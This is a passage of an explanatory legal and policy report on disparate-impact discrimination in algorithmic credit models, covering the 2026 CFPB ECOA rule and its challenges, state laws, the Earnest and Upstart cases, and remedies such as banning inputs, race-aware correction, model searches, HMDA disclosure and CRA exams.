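The rule's opponents have textual arguments too, but these are weaker. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" to describe unlawful barriers in *Griggs*, and that ECOA uses the same words. The CFPB answers that the Court used "because of" in the same way in that opinion, so "on the basis of" has no special connection with effects.

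Commenters also pointed to ECOA's section on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation "was intentional". They argued that this wording implies some violations are unintentional. That is true, but it proves little about discrimination, because a lender can also violate ECOA by accidentally failing to send a required notice explaining a refusal.

Congress considered bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination, but passed neither. The plaintiffs treat this as a sign that Congress accepted the effects test. But bills fail for many reasons, and appeals courts had not reached the consensus on ECOA that they had reached on the Fair Housing Act by 1988. Commenters counted one appeals court as squarely in favor of disparate-impact claims under ECOA, and the CFPB adds the Fifth Circuit. However, the Supreme Court later vacated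 the Fifth Circuit's 1987 decision on other grounds, and the CFPB says neither appeals court analyzed the statute's wording.

A judge who gives most weight to the statute's wording may well side with the CFPB, but one who asks what Congress meant by "discriminate" five years after *Griggs* has good reason to reject the agency's reading. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the agency.

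Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Morgan could therefore bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA today and ask the court to disregard the new rule.

Even if Morgan persuades the court that ECOA covers effects, Morgan might still lose the case, because ECOA protects lenders that act in good faith and in conformity with a CFPB rule, even if a court later declares the rule invalid. Morgan's lender could claim this protection for decisions it made after the rule took effect in July 2026. Morgan could reply that the rule contained no instruction to use tract default rates, so using them was not an act "in conformity" with it.

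### The suits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first suit on May 27, 2026, in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The other plaintiffs are Rise Economy, a California nonprofit, and BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that test lending for discrimination. The two companies say they have lost work because lenders now want less testing. If so, the rule is already changing how lenders check their models, but this evidence comes from companies that sell the testing.

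The plaintiffs claim that the rule contradicts ECOA, that the CFPB failed to justify it properly, and that the agency used a faulty procedure. Their procedural complaints include a 32-day comment period that ran over Thanksgiving and the lack of a required review of the effects on small businesses. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes a further claim that the rule is invalid because of how the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, was appointed.

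The National Urban League and its co-plaintiff filed the second suit on October 29 in the federal district court in Massachusetts. Rouzer reports that they also challenge the rule's narrower ban on discouraging applicants and its limits on special purpose credit programs. Neither court appears to have ruled by early December 2026.

The effect of a ruling would depend on the reason for it. If a judge strikes down the rule because the comment period was too short or Vought lacked authority, the old wording of Regulation B could return without any decision on what ECOA means. The CFPB could then try again with a better procedure. A ruling on what the statute means would be more useful to Morgan, but a district judge's decision would not bind courts elsewhere.

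### HUD's proposal and the Fair Housing Act

On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed to delete its disparate-impact regulation. Its approach differed from the CFPB's in that HUD did not propose to declare that the Fair Housing Act excludes disparate-impact claims. The proposal was not yet final when the National Consumer Law Center described it in mid-2026.

HUD has changed its position on the test several times. It adopted the regulation in 2013 and issued a version more favorable to defendants in 2020, but a Massachusetts federal court blocked that version before it took effect. HUD restored the 2013 test in 2023. It now argues that the regulation is unnecessary because case law keeps developing and, after *Loper Bright*, courts owe the agency's interpretation no deference.

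Morgan can bring a disparate-impact claim over a mortgage even without HUD's regulation, because the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that the Fair Housing Act itself allows such claims. That right would end only if Congress changed the law or the Court overruled its decision.

Deleting the regulation could still reopen arguments about who must prove what. Under HUD's test, Morgan has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. In *Resident Advisory Board v. Rizzo* (1977), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, instead required the defendant to show that no such alternative would serve its purpose. A plaintiff there might try to revive that approach. The lender would probably succeed by answering that *Inclusive Communities* describes the alternative as something the plaintiff must show.

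If HUD stops pursuing complaints about discriminatory effects, the practical loss could be larger than the legal one. A person who complains to HUD does not need to pay a lawyer, and HUD can investigate the lender. Without HUD's help, Morgan would still have the right to sue but would have to find a lawyer and an expert who can examine a credit model.

### State rules and state attorneys general

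State law matters most for loans that the Fair Housing Act does not cover. According to the National Consumer Law Center, every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute. Some states apply these statutes to discriminatory effects through regulations, others do so through court decisions, and many have not settled the question. A state court interpreting its own statute does not have to follow the CFPB. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules, so a national lender may still need to test its models for disparities.

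New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule on December 15, 2025, under its Law Against Discrimination. That law covers loans for any purpose, whether or not a home secures them. The lender must prove that a practice with a disparate impact is necessary, as at the second step of HUD's test. Morgan's lender therefore could not simply assert that the tract default rate improves its predictions.

The Mortgage Bankers Association, a lenders' trade group, sued over the New Jersey rule on September 3, 2026. If the association wins, disparate-impact claims in the state would not necessarily end, because New Jersey courts recognized them before the rule existed. But lenders and borrowers could be left to argue the details of proof case by case.

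Other states have acted since the federal changes. Maryland wrote protections against discriminatory effects into its fair housing law in May 2026, and New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law. Fourteen attorneys general issued fair-lending guidance on September 17, 2026. Such guidance indicates what the officials may investigate, but it cannot create a claim that a state's statute does not allow.

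Many credit card issuers are national banks, which the federal government charters and supervises. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), a case that began with New York's inquiry into racial disparities in mortgage lending, the Supreme Court held that a state attorney general may sue a national bank to enforce state fair-lending law. But the attorney general may not use state subpoenas to inspect the bank's records before suing. This limit is serious for credit models because the state may have to sue before it can learn which inputs a model uses.

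### Earnest and the average default rate of a school

The recent case most similar to Morgan's involved schools instead of neighborhoods. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a company that refinances student loans. Earnest's model used the cohort default rate of the applicant's school, which is the share of its former students who default on federal loans within about three years of starting repayment. The attorney general alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or offered worse terms.

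A school's default rate has the same basic weakness as a tract's, because it describes other people's defaults. The mismatch may be greater for schools, since the federal rate includes students who dropped out, while people who refinance are typically graduates with jobs. Earnest could have argued that the rate is relevant to each graduate because a school affects its graduates' earnings, but that argument is weaker when the lender already knows the applicant's income.

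The settlement shows that a state is willing to challenge a credit model's use of a group average, even when the model never uses race. It is weaker as a precedent because no court decided whether the input was illegal, and because the case also covered other practices, including a rule that automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card. The $2.5 million therefore doesn't show how much the default-rate claim was worth on its own.

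### Could unfair-practices law fill the gap?

Massachusetts based its case partly on consumer-protection law, which offers another way to challenge a credit model. Federal law forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices (UDAP), and states have similar statutes. Under the federal definition, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In *Algorithmic UDAP*, Gillis and colleagues compare this test with disparate impact and treat the two as separate standards.

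Morgan could make a plausible case on the first two points. Being refused a loan is a substantial injury. Morgan could avoid the tract's default rate only by moving, and might not know the lender used it. If the lender had also told applicants that it judged them solely on their own credit records, that statement would be deceptive regardless of the model's racial effects.

The third point of the unfairness test is harder, because it counts benefits to everyone. In the worked example, dropping the tract default rate led to 60 more approvals for Black applicants and 40 fewer for white applicants. The lender could count those 40 white applicants' loans as a benefit of keeping the feature. If white applicants had lost 60 approvals instead of 40, the racial effect would have been larger, but the gains and losses in approvals would have canceled out. Unfairness law is therefore better suited to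 a feature that hurts borrowers and adds almost nothing to accuracy than to one that moves credit from one group to another.

Federal agencies have tried to treat discrimination as an unfair practice, with mixed results. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission applied this approach to discriminatory charges to customers by Passport, a group of car dealerships, and the company settled. The CFPB told its examiners that year to look for discrimination as a form of unfairness, but a federal judge in Texas ruled in 2023 that Congress had not given the agency that power. Private plaintiffs can't sue under the federal unfairness statutes, but they can under many state statutes, some of which exempt banks.

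### One model, three loans

Suppose Morgan's lender uses the same model, with the same tract default rate, for three different loans, and nobody at the lender intended to exclude Black borrowers.

If Morgan applies for a mortgage in a state with no effects rule of its own, Morgan would have to bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. Morgan has two years to sue and can do so without HUD or any other agency. The court would apply the three-step test, as in the worked example. An intent claim under either federal law would fail without evidence of a racial purpose.

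The Fair Housing Act does not apply to a credit card in the same state, and Morgan has no evidence for an intent claim under ECOA. To sue over effects, Morgan would have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread ECOA, and then overcome the lender's claim that it relied on the rule in good faith. An unfair-practices claim might be easier to start, if the state's law covers the lender, but it would not depend on the racial gap.

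For a mortgage in New Jersey, Morgan has the Fair Housing Act claim and a second disparate-impact claim under state law. Morgan could bring the state claim in court or before New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights. Neither HUD's proposal nor the CFPB's rule would remove that claim. For a credit card in New Jersey, Morgan would still have the state claim but not the Fair Housing Act claim.

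## Remedies that change the model

A lender facing a complaint like Morgan's could delete the tract default rate from its model, reduce the rate's weight, alter its values, or look for another model that refuses fewer Black applicants. Deleting the rate requires no data on anyone's race, but the other remedies usually require such data, and many lenders think using it is illegal.

### Banning the input

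California was one of several states that restricted neighborhood-based lending decisions in the 1970s. Its Holden Act of 1977 covers loans to buy, build, repair or refinance housing. The act's main rule, in Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 35810*, forbids lenders to discriminate because of "conditions, characteristics, or trends" in the area around the home. A lender may consider these only if it can show that doing so "in the particular case" is necessary to avoid an unsafe and unsound business practice. The notice that lenders give applicants, *Pursuant to California Health & Safety Code §35830*, includes no such exception for the area's racial makeup.

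The Act could help Morgan more than federal law does, because Morgan would not have to prove anything about race. If a tract's default rate is a characteristic of the area, the lender has to justify using it. The exception is for particular cases, so a formula that adds the same risk to every application from a tract fits it poorly. In its findings, which FindLaw reproduces, the legislature condemned refusals based on neighborhood conditions that are "unrelated to the creditworthiness of the applicant" or to the value of the property. The lender could argue that its figure is related to creditworthiness, but section 35810's ban does not include that qualification.

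The Act's wording leaves two large gaps. It covers only the area around the home that the loan will pay for, so if Morgan lives in the high-default tract and wants to buy a house in Ellis's, it doesn't address a model that uses Morgan's current address. It also doesn't cover car loans or credit cards.

How much accuracy a lender loses under a ban depends on how much the banned input improves predictions. In the worked example, deleting the tract default rate reduced AUC only from 0.780 to 0.776, but another lender might lose much more. A ban can fail if the remaining inputs carry the same information, a problem called redundant encoding. California's wording is broad enough to cover local house prices as well as default rates, but it would be harder to apply to a borrower's card transactions, which also vary by neighborhood.

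### Why the Meta settlement regulated results

In March 2019 Facebook settled lawsuits by the National Fair Housing Alliance, the American Civil Liberties Union and others, who objected that advertisers could choose which groups saw offers of housing, jobs and credit. Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting these offers by ZIP code, age or sex. Any area they chose would have to extend at least 15 miles from its center, which in most cities takes in both Black and white neighborhoods.

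On Facebook, an advertiser chooses only who is eligible to see an advertisement, and Facebook's software then selects which of those people see it, largely by predicting who will respond. In 2019 a team led by researchers at Northeastern University bought job advertisements with identical targeting. Advertisements for lumber work reached an audience that was 72 percent white and 90 percent male, while those for taxi work reached one that was 75 percent Black. Removing ZIP codes from the advertiser's targeting options could not prevent these differences.

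The Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta, Facebook's parent company, limited how much the audience for a housing advertisement could differ from the people eligible to see it. Meta built a system that compares the two groups by sex and estimated race and adjusts delivery to bring them closer together. By the end of 2023, the difference by estimated race had to be no more than 10 percent for 81 percent of the advertisements with enough viewers to measure. Meta estimated race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), so it relied partly on users' locations to reduce racial differences in who saw the advertisements.

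A similar limit would be harder to justify for loan approvals. Showing someone an advertisement costs little and creates no risk of default, so there is rarely a good reason for one group to see it less often. Loan applicants differ in their ability to repay, and a lender required to approve the same share of every group would sometimes have to ignore those differences.

### Correcting the weight

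Deleting the tract default rate also discards any information it contains about risk apart from race. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to keep that information and included ZIP codes among their examples of contentious inputs. The lender includes race when training the model, so that location does not stand in for it. The lender then scores all applicants as if they were the same race.

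The earlier example of omitted-variable bias illustrates the steps. The table gives default rates for applicants who differ only in race and tract.

| Applicants from | Black applicants' default rate | White applicants' default rate | Share of applicants who are Black | Average default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracts like Ellis's | 5.8% | 3.8% | 10% | 4.0% |
| Tracts like Morgan's | 7.6% | 5.6% | 70% | 7.0% |

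A model trained only on the tract estimates the averages in the last column, which are 3 points apart. If race is added, the model estimates the four separate rates, and the two kinds of tract differ by only 1.8 points among applicants of the same race.

The lender then scores Morgan twice, once as a Black applicant (7.6 percent) and once as a white one (5.6 percent). It averages the two scores, weighting each by that race's share of all its applicants. If 10 percent of them are Black, Morgan's estimate is 0.1 × 7.6 + 0.9 × 5.6 = 5.8 percent. The same calculation gives Ellis 0.1 × 5.8 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 4.0 percent. The lender doesn't need to know either applicant's race to do this.

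Morgan is now below the 6 percent limit, but the method does not guarantee this result. If 40 percent of the lender's applicants were Black, the estimates would be 4.6 percent for Ellis and 6.4 percent for Morgan, and the lender would still refuse Morgan unless it changed its limit. The correction reduces the difference between the tracts to 1.8 points but does not set a target for approvals.

The correction also makes some predictions less accurate. Among 1,000 applicants like Morgan, 70 will default, but the corrected model predicts 58. A lender that based its interest rates on these estimates would charge the group too little. Without any location data the error would be larger, because if Ellis's tract is typical, the model would predict only 40 defaults. Pope and Sydnor claim that the correction is more accurate than a ban, and the example supports this.

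Training with race corrects every input at once, while a ban has to name each one, so the lender doesn't have to identify which combinations of inputs stand in for race. But the method requires good data about race, which a car lender lacks, and it doesn't remove the remaining 1.8 points, even if past discrimination caused part of them.

Prince and Schwarcz list a similar remedy, which would require firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect inputs. They also suggest requiring firms to collect and disclose data on protected characteristics, which would give a car lender the records needed for this correction.

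### Is it legal to train a model with race?

Many lenders fear that using race to build a model is disparate treatment, even if the finished model doesn't use race as an input. A bank lawyer told Black and colleagues that people in the industry don't think they can factor demographics into a model directly, even to reduce discrimination.

A reasonable legal argument supports this fear. A lender that changes a weight after studying race has changed some applicants' results for a reason connected with race. In the example, the correction lowers Morgan's estimate by 1.2 points but raises the estimate by 0.2 points in a tract where every applicant is white. A white applicant there who was previously just under the limit could lose a loan. That person might cite *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions. The word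 "advantaging" in the CFPB's 2026 comment could also support the claim.

Defenders of the practice reply that the finished model gives the same score to any two people with the same data. Morgan's white neighbors get the same 1.2-point reduction as Morgan. The lender used race to measure how much of location's weight depended on race, then removed that part. Xiang (2022) goes further and describes using protected-class data, or proxies for it, as technically necessary to reduce bias, partly because of omitted-variable bias.

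Sharma notes that lenders already use demographic data offline for other purposes, but considers it unsettled whether they may legally use it to develop models. Pope and Sydnor's correction seems easier to defend than a search for the model with the highest Black approval rate. The correction follows the same steps whichever group benefits, while a lender running the search chooses a model partly because of its approval rate for Black applicants.

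A mortgage lender challenged for seeking a less discriminatory model can answer that the Fair Housing Act may make it liable for rejecting one. It would be odd for the law to require such alternatives and forbid lenders to look for them. A car lender can't rely on the same answer if courts accept the CFPB's view that ECOA does not cover disparate impact, though some state laws would still support it. The CFPB's rule may therefore make lenders less afraid of being sued over their models but also more cautious about correcting them.

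### Adjusting the feature

A lender can also change an input's values before the credit model receives them. Sharma's example is the length of an applicant's credit history, which helps predict repayment but can reveal age. If the lender records every history longer than twenty years as twenty, the input no longer identifies the oldest applicants but still distinguishes a two-year history from a ten-year one.

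Sharma's 2026 paper extends this idea with a second model, called an adjuster. It calculates a correction for each applicant from the other inputs:

adjusted feature = original feature + correction based on the other inputs

In simplified form, the adjuster learns corrections that minimize

highest group share in any region + λ × size of the corrections.

The first term is the share that Sharma's test for racial pockets measures, and the second discourages large changes. The lender chooses λ. A smaller value allows larger corrections, which hide group membership better but usually reduce predictive value more. The adjuster requires data on race only during training.

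On artificial data, again with 20 percent group members, the method reduced proxy capacity, measured as the highest group share, by 35 to 72 percent. In one case, the share fell from 83 percent to 45 percent with a neural network as the adjuster, and to 24 percent with a set of decision trees.

The adjusted features also kept much of their predictive value. Highly predictive proxies raised AUC by 0.042 to 0.051 before adjustment and kept 68 to 90 percent of that gain afterward. Weakly predictive proxies kept 39 to 137 percent, but their original gains were only 0.003 to 0.012, so these percentages mean little.

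The high accuracy could partly come from a weakness in the method. The credit model receives the same inputs the adjuster uses to calculate its correction. Suppose the adjuster lowers the tract default rate from 9 to 6 percent for applicants with a certain combination of inputs. A flexible credit model could learn to add the 3 points back for that combination. The adjusted feature would pass the test by itself, but the model could still make nearly the same decisions as before. Sharma's experiments measure the feature's proxy capacity and the model's accuracy, but not gaps in decisions between groups, so they can't show whether this happened.

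In the test on real data, Sharma used 2018 census data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The test did not involve location or credit. Sharma chose education as the feature to adjust because people who did not finish high school were disproportionately likely to belong to the census category "some other race alone". Removing education lowered AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. After adjustment with a neural network, education kept between 51 and 89 percent of its contribution, depending on λ. At a middle setting, the highest group share fell from 29 to 16 percent and education kept about three-quarters of its contribution.

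Education is a mild case. Sharma set the strength of evidence, B, at 3, and education would have passed easily at 19, the value used in the artificial tests. A census tract can reveal much more about race than education does, so the adjuster would have to make larger changes. The adjuster also works by adding a number to the feature, so it can change a tract's default rate but not the tract's label.

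Upstart, Sharma's employer, has used a simpler adjustment for schools, according to the law firm Relman Colfax's final report on the company's credit model, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). The model grouped schools by their graduates' average income, which could put schools that mainly serve minority students at a disadvantage. Upstart therefore compared each of these schools with the average for minority-serving schools. If graduates of minority-serving schools earned $40,000 on average and one such school's graduates earned $44,000, the model would treat that school as 10 percent above the average for all schools.

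A lender could similarly compare Morgan's tract with other mostly Black tracts. But it would then look up a neighborhood's racial makeup to decide how to treat applicants who live there. Even if this helped Morgan, it would be harder to defend than a correction that uses race only in training, because redlining law applies to decisions based on the racial makeup of an area.

### Searching for another model

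A lender can search for a model with a smaller racial gap. Most of the practitioners who described such searches to Black and colleagues used a "drop-one" method, retraining the model without each input in turn. A few described training thousands of candidate models with different designs and choosing the fairest of those that performed almost as well as the original.

Drop-one testing takes little computation but misses most of the alternatives. With 30 inputs, it tests only 30 of the more than one billion possible combinations. It also handles redundant encoding poorly, because the lender never tries removing two overlapping inputs together.

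In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) proposed starting with different types of model. Most of the researchers work at the National Fair Housing Alliance. They trained five types on federal mortgage data from 2021, including logistic regression (a standard statistical method) and a random forest (which combines many decision trees). The inputs included the census tract's population, its income relative to the surrounding area, and its number of owner-occupied homes. Some versions also included race.

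Racial disparities varied widely with the type of model. On one measure of error, the gap between Black and white applicants was 4 percentage points for a model that compares each application with the most similar past ones, and 43 points for the random forest. When the researchers left out race, the random forest had the highest expected value of loans but denied more Black applicants than the other types of model. A small lender that can't afford to train thousands of models could still make this kind of comparison.

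But these results are weak evidence of which model would predict repayment best. Like the simulations on Boston-area mortgages, the study used lenders' past approvals in place of repayment records. The researchers assumed that every approved loan was repaid and every refused applicant would have defaulted. The study also did not isolate the effect of location, since it did not compare the same model with and without the tract's income and housing data. Adding race reduced denials of Black applicants in several models, but a lender could not legally use race as an input when scoring real applicants.

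### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of a search for less discriminatory alternatives to a working credit model involves Upstart. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, a consumer group, argued that the company's use of educational data could harm borrowers of color. Upstart agreed to let Relman Colfax, a civil-rights law firm, examine its model. The agreement required the firm to look for alternatives that "maintain" the model's predictiveness (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The two sides later disagreed about how strictly to read that requirement.

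Relman Colfax's third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), found that the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the threshold the firm had chosen for starting a search. The firm had found no single input that seemed to act as a close proxy for race, but its method could not test combinations of inputs formed inside the model. Upstart called such gaps an "industry-wide challenge" with roots in decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

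The monitor's software tried many combinations of inputs and model settings. It rejected models that created significant new disparities for another protected group, such as women or older people. The table compares Upstart's existing model with the two alternatives that the report discusses in most detail. Points are units of a confidential measure of prediction error.

| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
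|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models improved the ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 raised it to at least 0.90 for every group. Upstart would have earned more in fees under either model, because more people would have taken out loans. The banks and investors that funded the loans would have paid the direct cost, although Upstart might then have lost some of their business.

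### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

Relman Colfax based its answer on the uncertainty in Upstart's own measurements. Upstart divided its past loans into five parts, trained the model on four, measured its error on the fifth, and repeated this until it had used every part for testing. The average error had a standard error of 10 points, so if Upstart repeated the exercise on similar data, the new average would have about a 68 percent chance of falling within 10 points of the original. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this much uncertainty when it adopted the model, so it should also accept an alternative whose average error was up to 10 points higher. Model 2 met that standard, but Model 4 did not.

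Upstart compared the two models' errors directly on the same loans. Suppose the current model's errors on five parts of the data are 480, 495, 500, 505 and 520, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The current model's average is 500, with a standard error of about 6.5. The alternative's average of 505 is within that margin, so the monitor would accept it. Upstart would reject it because it was worse on all five parts.

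Upstart's method is better for deciding which model is more accurate, because it removes the variation caused by some loans being harder to predict than others. But it doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter. The monitor trained a simplified pair of models on earlier loans, then tested both on loans from early 2019. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on the later loans. This suggests that a small advantage in development may not last. The evidence is limited because the monitor had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's inputs.

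A weakness of the monitor's standard is that its range reflects how precisely the lender has measured the model's error, not how much loss of accuracy the lender can tolerate. The monitor calculated that using 15 measurements instead of five would reduce the range from 10 points to about 5. A lender with more data could therefore refuse alternatives that a smaller lender would have to accept, even if the larger lender could more easily tolerate the loss.

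A lender's other decisions may be a better guide to how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. Some institutions don't rebuild a model until its performance falls by 5 percent, and they would struggle to argue that a smaller loss is unacceptable when it reduces discrimination. Upstart usually replaces its model only if the new one reduces the error by at least 1 point, so a loss of less than 1 point is unimportant by its own standard. Model 2's loss of 4.8 points is larger than that, and a 3.6 percent fall in investors' profit is not obviously trivial. But the profit estimate assumed that the existing model's predictions were exactly right.

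No court had to decide, because Upstart replaced the model before the monitor, Relman Colfax, finished its analysis. In its 2024 report, Relman Colfax wrote that Upstart had adopted nearly all its other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but still rejected the monitor's standard for accuracy. Upstart argued that it depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor replied that alternatives usually perform at least slightly worse, since developers have tuned the original model for the chosen measure. A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy will therefore rarely adopt an alternative, and its search risks becoming "window-dressing".

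Upstart said that its own approach could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not verify this. The company had developed a search based on adversarial debiasing, in which one model is trained to reduce the disparities that a second model detects in it. Citing the cost, Upstart planned to use this method only when the adverse impact ratio fell below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would generally use a more traditional search.

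*Students for Fair Admissions* has also prompted proposals for clearer limits. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law journal article, suggests that lawmakers gradually develop caps on how strongly a model's inputs may stand in for protected traits. Under this proposal, plaintiffs would have to find the less discriminatory alternative, provided they can get the data needed to test one. Relman Colfax's work took more than three years, even with Upstart's cooperation and a team of statisticians.

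## Remedies that change the lender

Relman Colfax could test alternatives to Upstart's model only because Upstart agreed to give the firm access. The older remedies for redlining mostly changed how lenders operated without changing their formulas for approving loans. Congress made lenders publish their mortgage records and told banks to serve the places where they did business. Regulators sent examiners to check, and settlements required individual lenders to open branches and subsidize loans.

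### What mortgage lenders must publish

Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most mortgage lenders report each application, with the property's census tract, the applicant's race, sex and income, and the lender's decision. Since 2018 the records have also included the interest rate, the property's value and the applicant's debts relative to income. Anyone can download the public version and add up the figures by tract.

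The Justice Department's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2022) against Lakeland Bank, a New Jersey lender, uses these records to compare the bank with lenders of similar size. From 2015 to 2021, Lakeland received 5,957 mortgage applications in five counties in and around Newark. Only 4.7 percent were for homes in tracts where most residents were Black or Hispanic, while the other lenders got 25 percent of their applications from those tracts. Lakeland made 3.9 percent of its loans there, compared with just over 20 percent for the other lenders.

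These percentages imply about 280 applications and 152 loans, so roughly 54 percent of Lakeland's applications from these tracts led to loans, compared with about half for the other lenders. Lakeland does not seem to have rejected an unusually large share of applicants. Its shortfall arose earlier, because few people in these neighborhoods applied. For Ellis and Morgan's lender, the gap could arise at the approval stage instead.

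The public file would not show why. Lenders choose reasons for a denial from a short list that includes credit history, employment history and debt relative to income, but nothing about the neighborhood. Morgan's lender could choose "other" and write in an explanation, but the public file omits that explanation. The file includes the brand of credit score a lender used, but not the score itself, to protect applicants' privacy. It contains nothing about the inputs to a lender's own model.

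No comparable national file exists for car loans, credit cards or personal loans. In 2010 Congress ordered one for small-business loans, but the CFPB has repeatedly postponed the start of reporting.

Disclosure would be more useful for learned models if lenders also listed the location features their models use and reported how many applicants of each race they would approve with and without those features. Applicants are unlikely to game a published list, because few people will move house to improve a credit score. Lenders might more reasonably object that competitors could use the list to copy the model. A lender could avoid that by giving the list to its regulator and publishing only the counts.

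### How a Community Reinvestment Act exam works

The Community Reinvestment Act covers banks, but not credit unions or independent mortgage companies. Each bank draws one or more assessment areas around its offices. Examiners look at how much the bank lends in low- and moderate-income tracts, where the median family income is below 80 percent of the median for the wider area. They compare that lending with the number of homeowners there and with other lenders' records. They also consider borrowers' own incomes and, at larger banks, branches and community investments.

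The bank receives one of four ratings. Venable notes that a rating below satisfactory can affect a bank's ability to merge or open branches. That is a serious threat to a growing bank, but it matters less to a bank that plans to do neither.

The rules forbid assessment areas that reflect illegal discrimination or arbitrarily leave out lower-income tracts. According to the complaint, Lakeland's assessment area included only 11 of the 141 majority-Black and Hispanic tracts in Essex County, which contains Newark. The complaint also alleged that the area included mostly white parts of neighboring Union and Somerset counties but none of their majority-Black and Hispanic tracts. The settlement required an area that covers all three counties, according to the Justice Department's case page for *United States v. Lakeland Bank*.

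This kind of exam is useful when a lender decides by model, because examiners count loans and can notice that a bank lends little in a tract without knowing the model's inputs or proving anyone's intent. But they count by income, not race. If Morgan's neighbors are mostly Black and earn middle-class incomes, the bank gets no special credit for lending there. It does get credit for a mortgage to a well-paid newcomer in a poor tract, even if its model leads it to reject the people who already live there.

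Assessment areas work poorly for online lenders. An online bank whose only office is in Salt Lake City can lend in all fifty states, but examiners concentrate on its record around that city. A 2023 rule would generally have added an assessment area wherever a large bank made at least 150 mortgages or 400 small-business loans a year for two years in a row. A federal judge in Texas blocked the rule in March 2024. In July 2025 the three bank regulators proposed to withdraw it and return to the 1995 framework, which examiners had continued to use. Even the 2023 rule would not have covered nonbank lenders.

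There is fairly good evidence that the Act raised lending somewhat. Ding and Nakamura (2017) studied Philadelphia after a 2014 change in metropolitan boundaries altered which tracts counted as lower-income. Because the change affected the income benchmark and not the neighborhoods themselves, it came close to an experiment. In tracts that lost their lower-income status, banks covered by the Act made over 10 percent fewer home-purchase loans. Other lenders made up about half of the decline, relying more on riskier and costlier government-insured mortgages.

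Agarwal, Benmelech and colleagues (2012) compared banks undergoing an exam with other banks lending in the same tract in the same month. Banks lent about 5 percent more around an exam, but loans made in that period defaulted about 15 percent more often, enough to raise a default rate of 4.0 percent to 4.6 percent. The effects were strongest when investors were eagerly buying risky mortgages, so they might be smaller in an ordinary market.

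### What examiners changed inside banks

Examiners checking compliance with the Fair Housing Act and ECOA look more closely at a lender's methods. The interviews by Black and colleagues are the best evidence of how these exams affect credit models. The researchers approached more than 100 people and interviewed 35, from dozens of organizations. Every interviewee who worked at a lender covered by the fair-lending laws described a compliance unit.

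Participants said that regulators drove the search for less discriminatory models much more than lawsuits did. "We go through fair lending exams all the time," said one lawyer, whose firm searched for such models mainly to avoid an unpleasant exam. An applicant might never suspect discrimination, but an examiner can ask to see a model before anyone complains.

Exams also influenced what firms left untested. One engineer said that firms mostly checked for disparities by race and sex because that seemed to satisfy regulators, although the law also protects other traits. Another firm often skipped statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data.

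A third firm compared each model's predicted default rates for racial groups with the groups' past default rates, and rated the model low-risk if it did not widen the existing gap. A model that uses the tract default rate could easily pass that check. In the earlier example of omitted-variable bias, the predicted gap was smaller than the real one, even though part of the weight on location came from its link to race.

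When a test finds a problem, fair-lending staff can only advise. Business executives decide whether to adopt an alternative model, and they may choose to accept the legal risk instead. Some firms tolerated no loss of performance. One participant described modelers who would refuse an alternative that scored 0.49 on a measure of how well it separates defaulters from repayers, because the current model scored 0.50. Such a firm would also reject Morgan's alternative.

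Many firms also keep data about race away from the people who build models. A separate team tests the models, and the builders may not see the results. One engineer said that builders whose model failed would hear only that they had to change it. The testers might know that the tract default rate was causing a gap, while the builders, who could reduce its weight, had to guess the cause. Another firm gave builders an automatic estimate of bias but limited how often they could run it, because after 150 attempts they could in effect work out applicants' race.

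This separation helps explain why dropping one input at a time is still the most common fix. It requires little discussion between the teams, and firms believe regulators accept it. Several participants thought it no longer worked on complex models. Unsure what regulators wanted, some firms tried better methods and others concentrated on paperwork to justify the model they already had.

The researchers did not interview anyone from smaller institutions or state regulators, and participants may have wanted to make their firms look good. The study also can't show whether exams led to more approvals for Black applicants. But the lawyers and engineers complained about their own employers' methods, which makes them fairly credible about what made those employers test.

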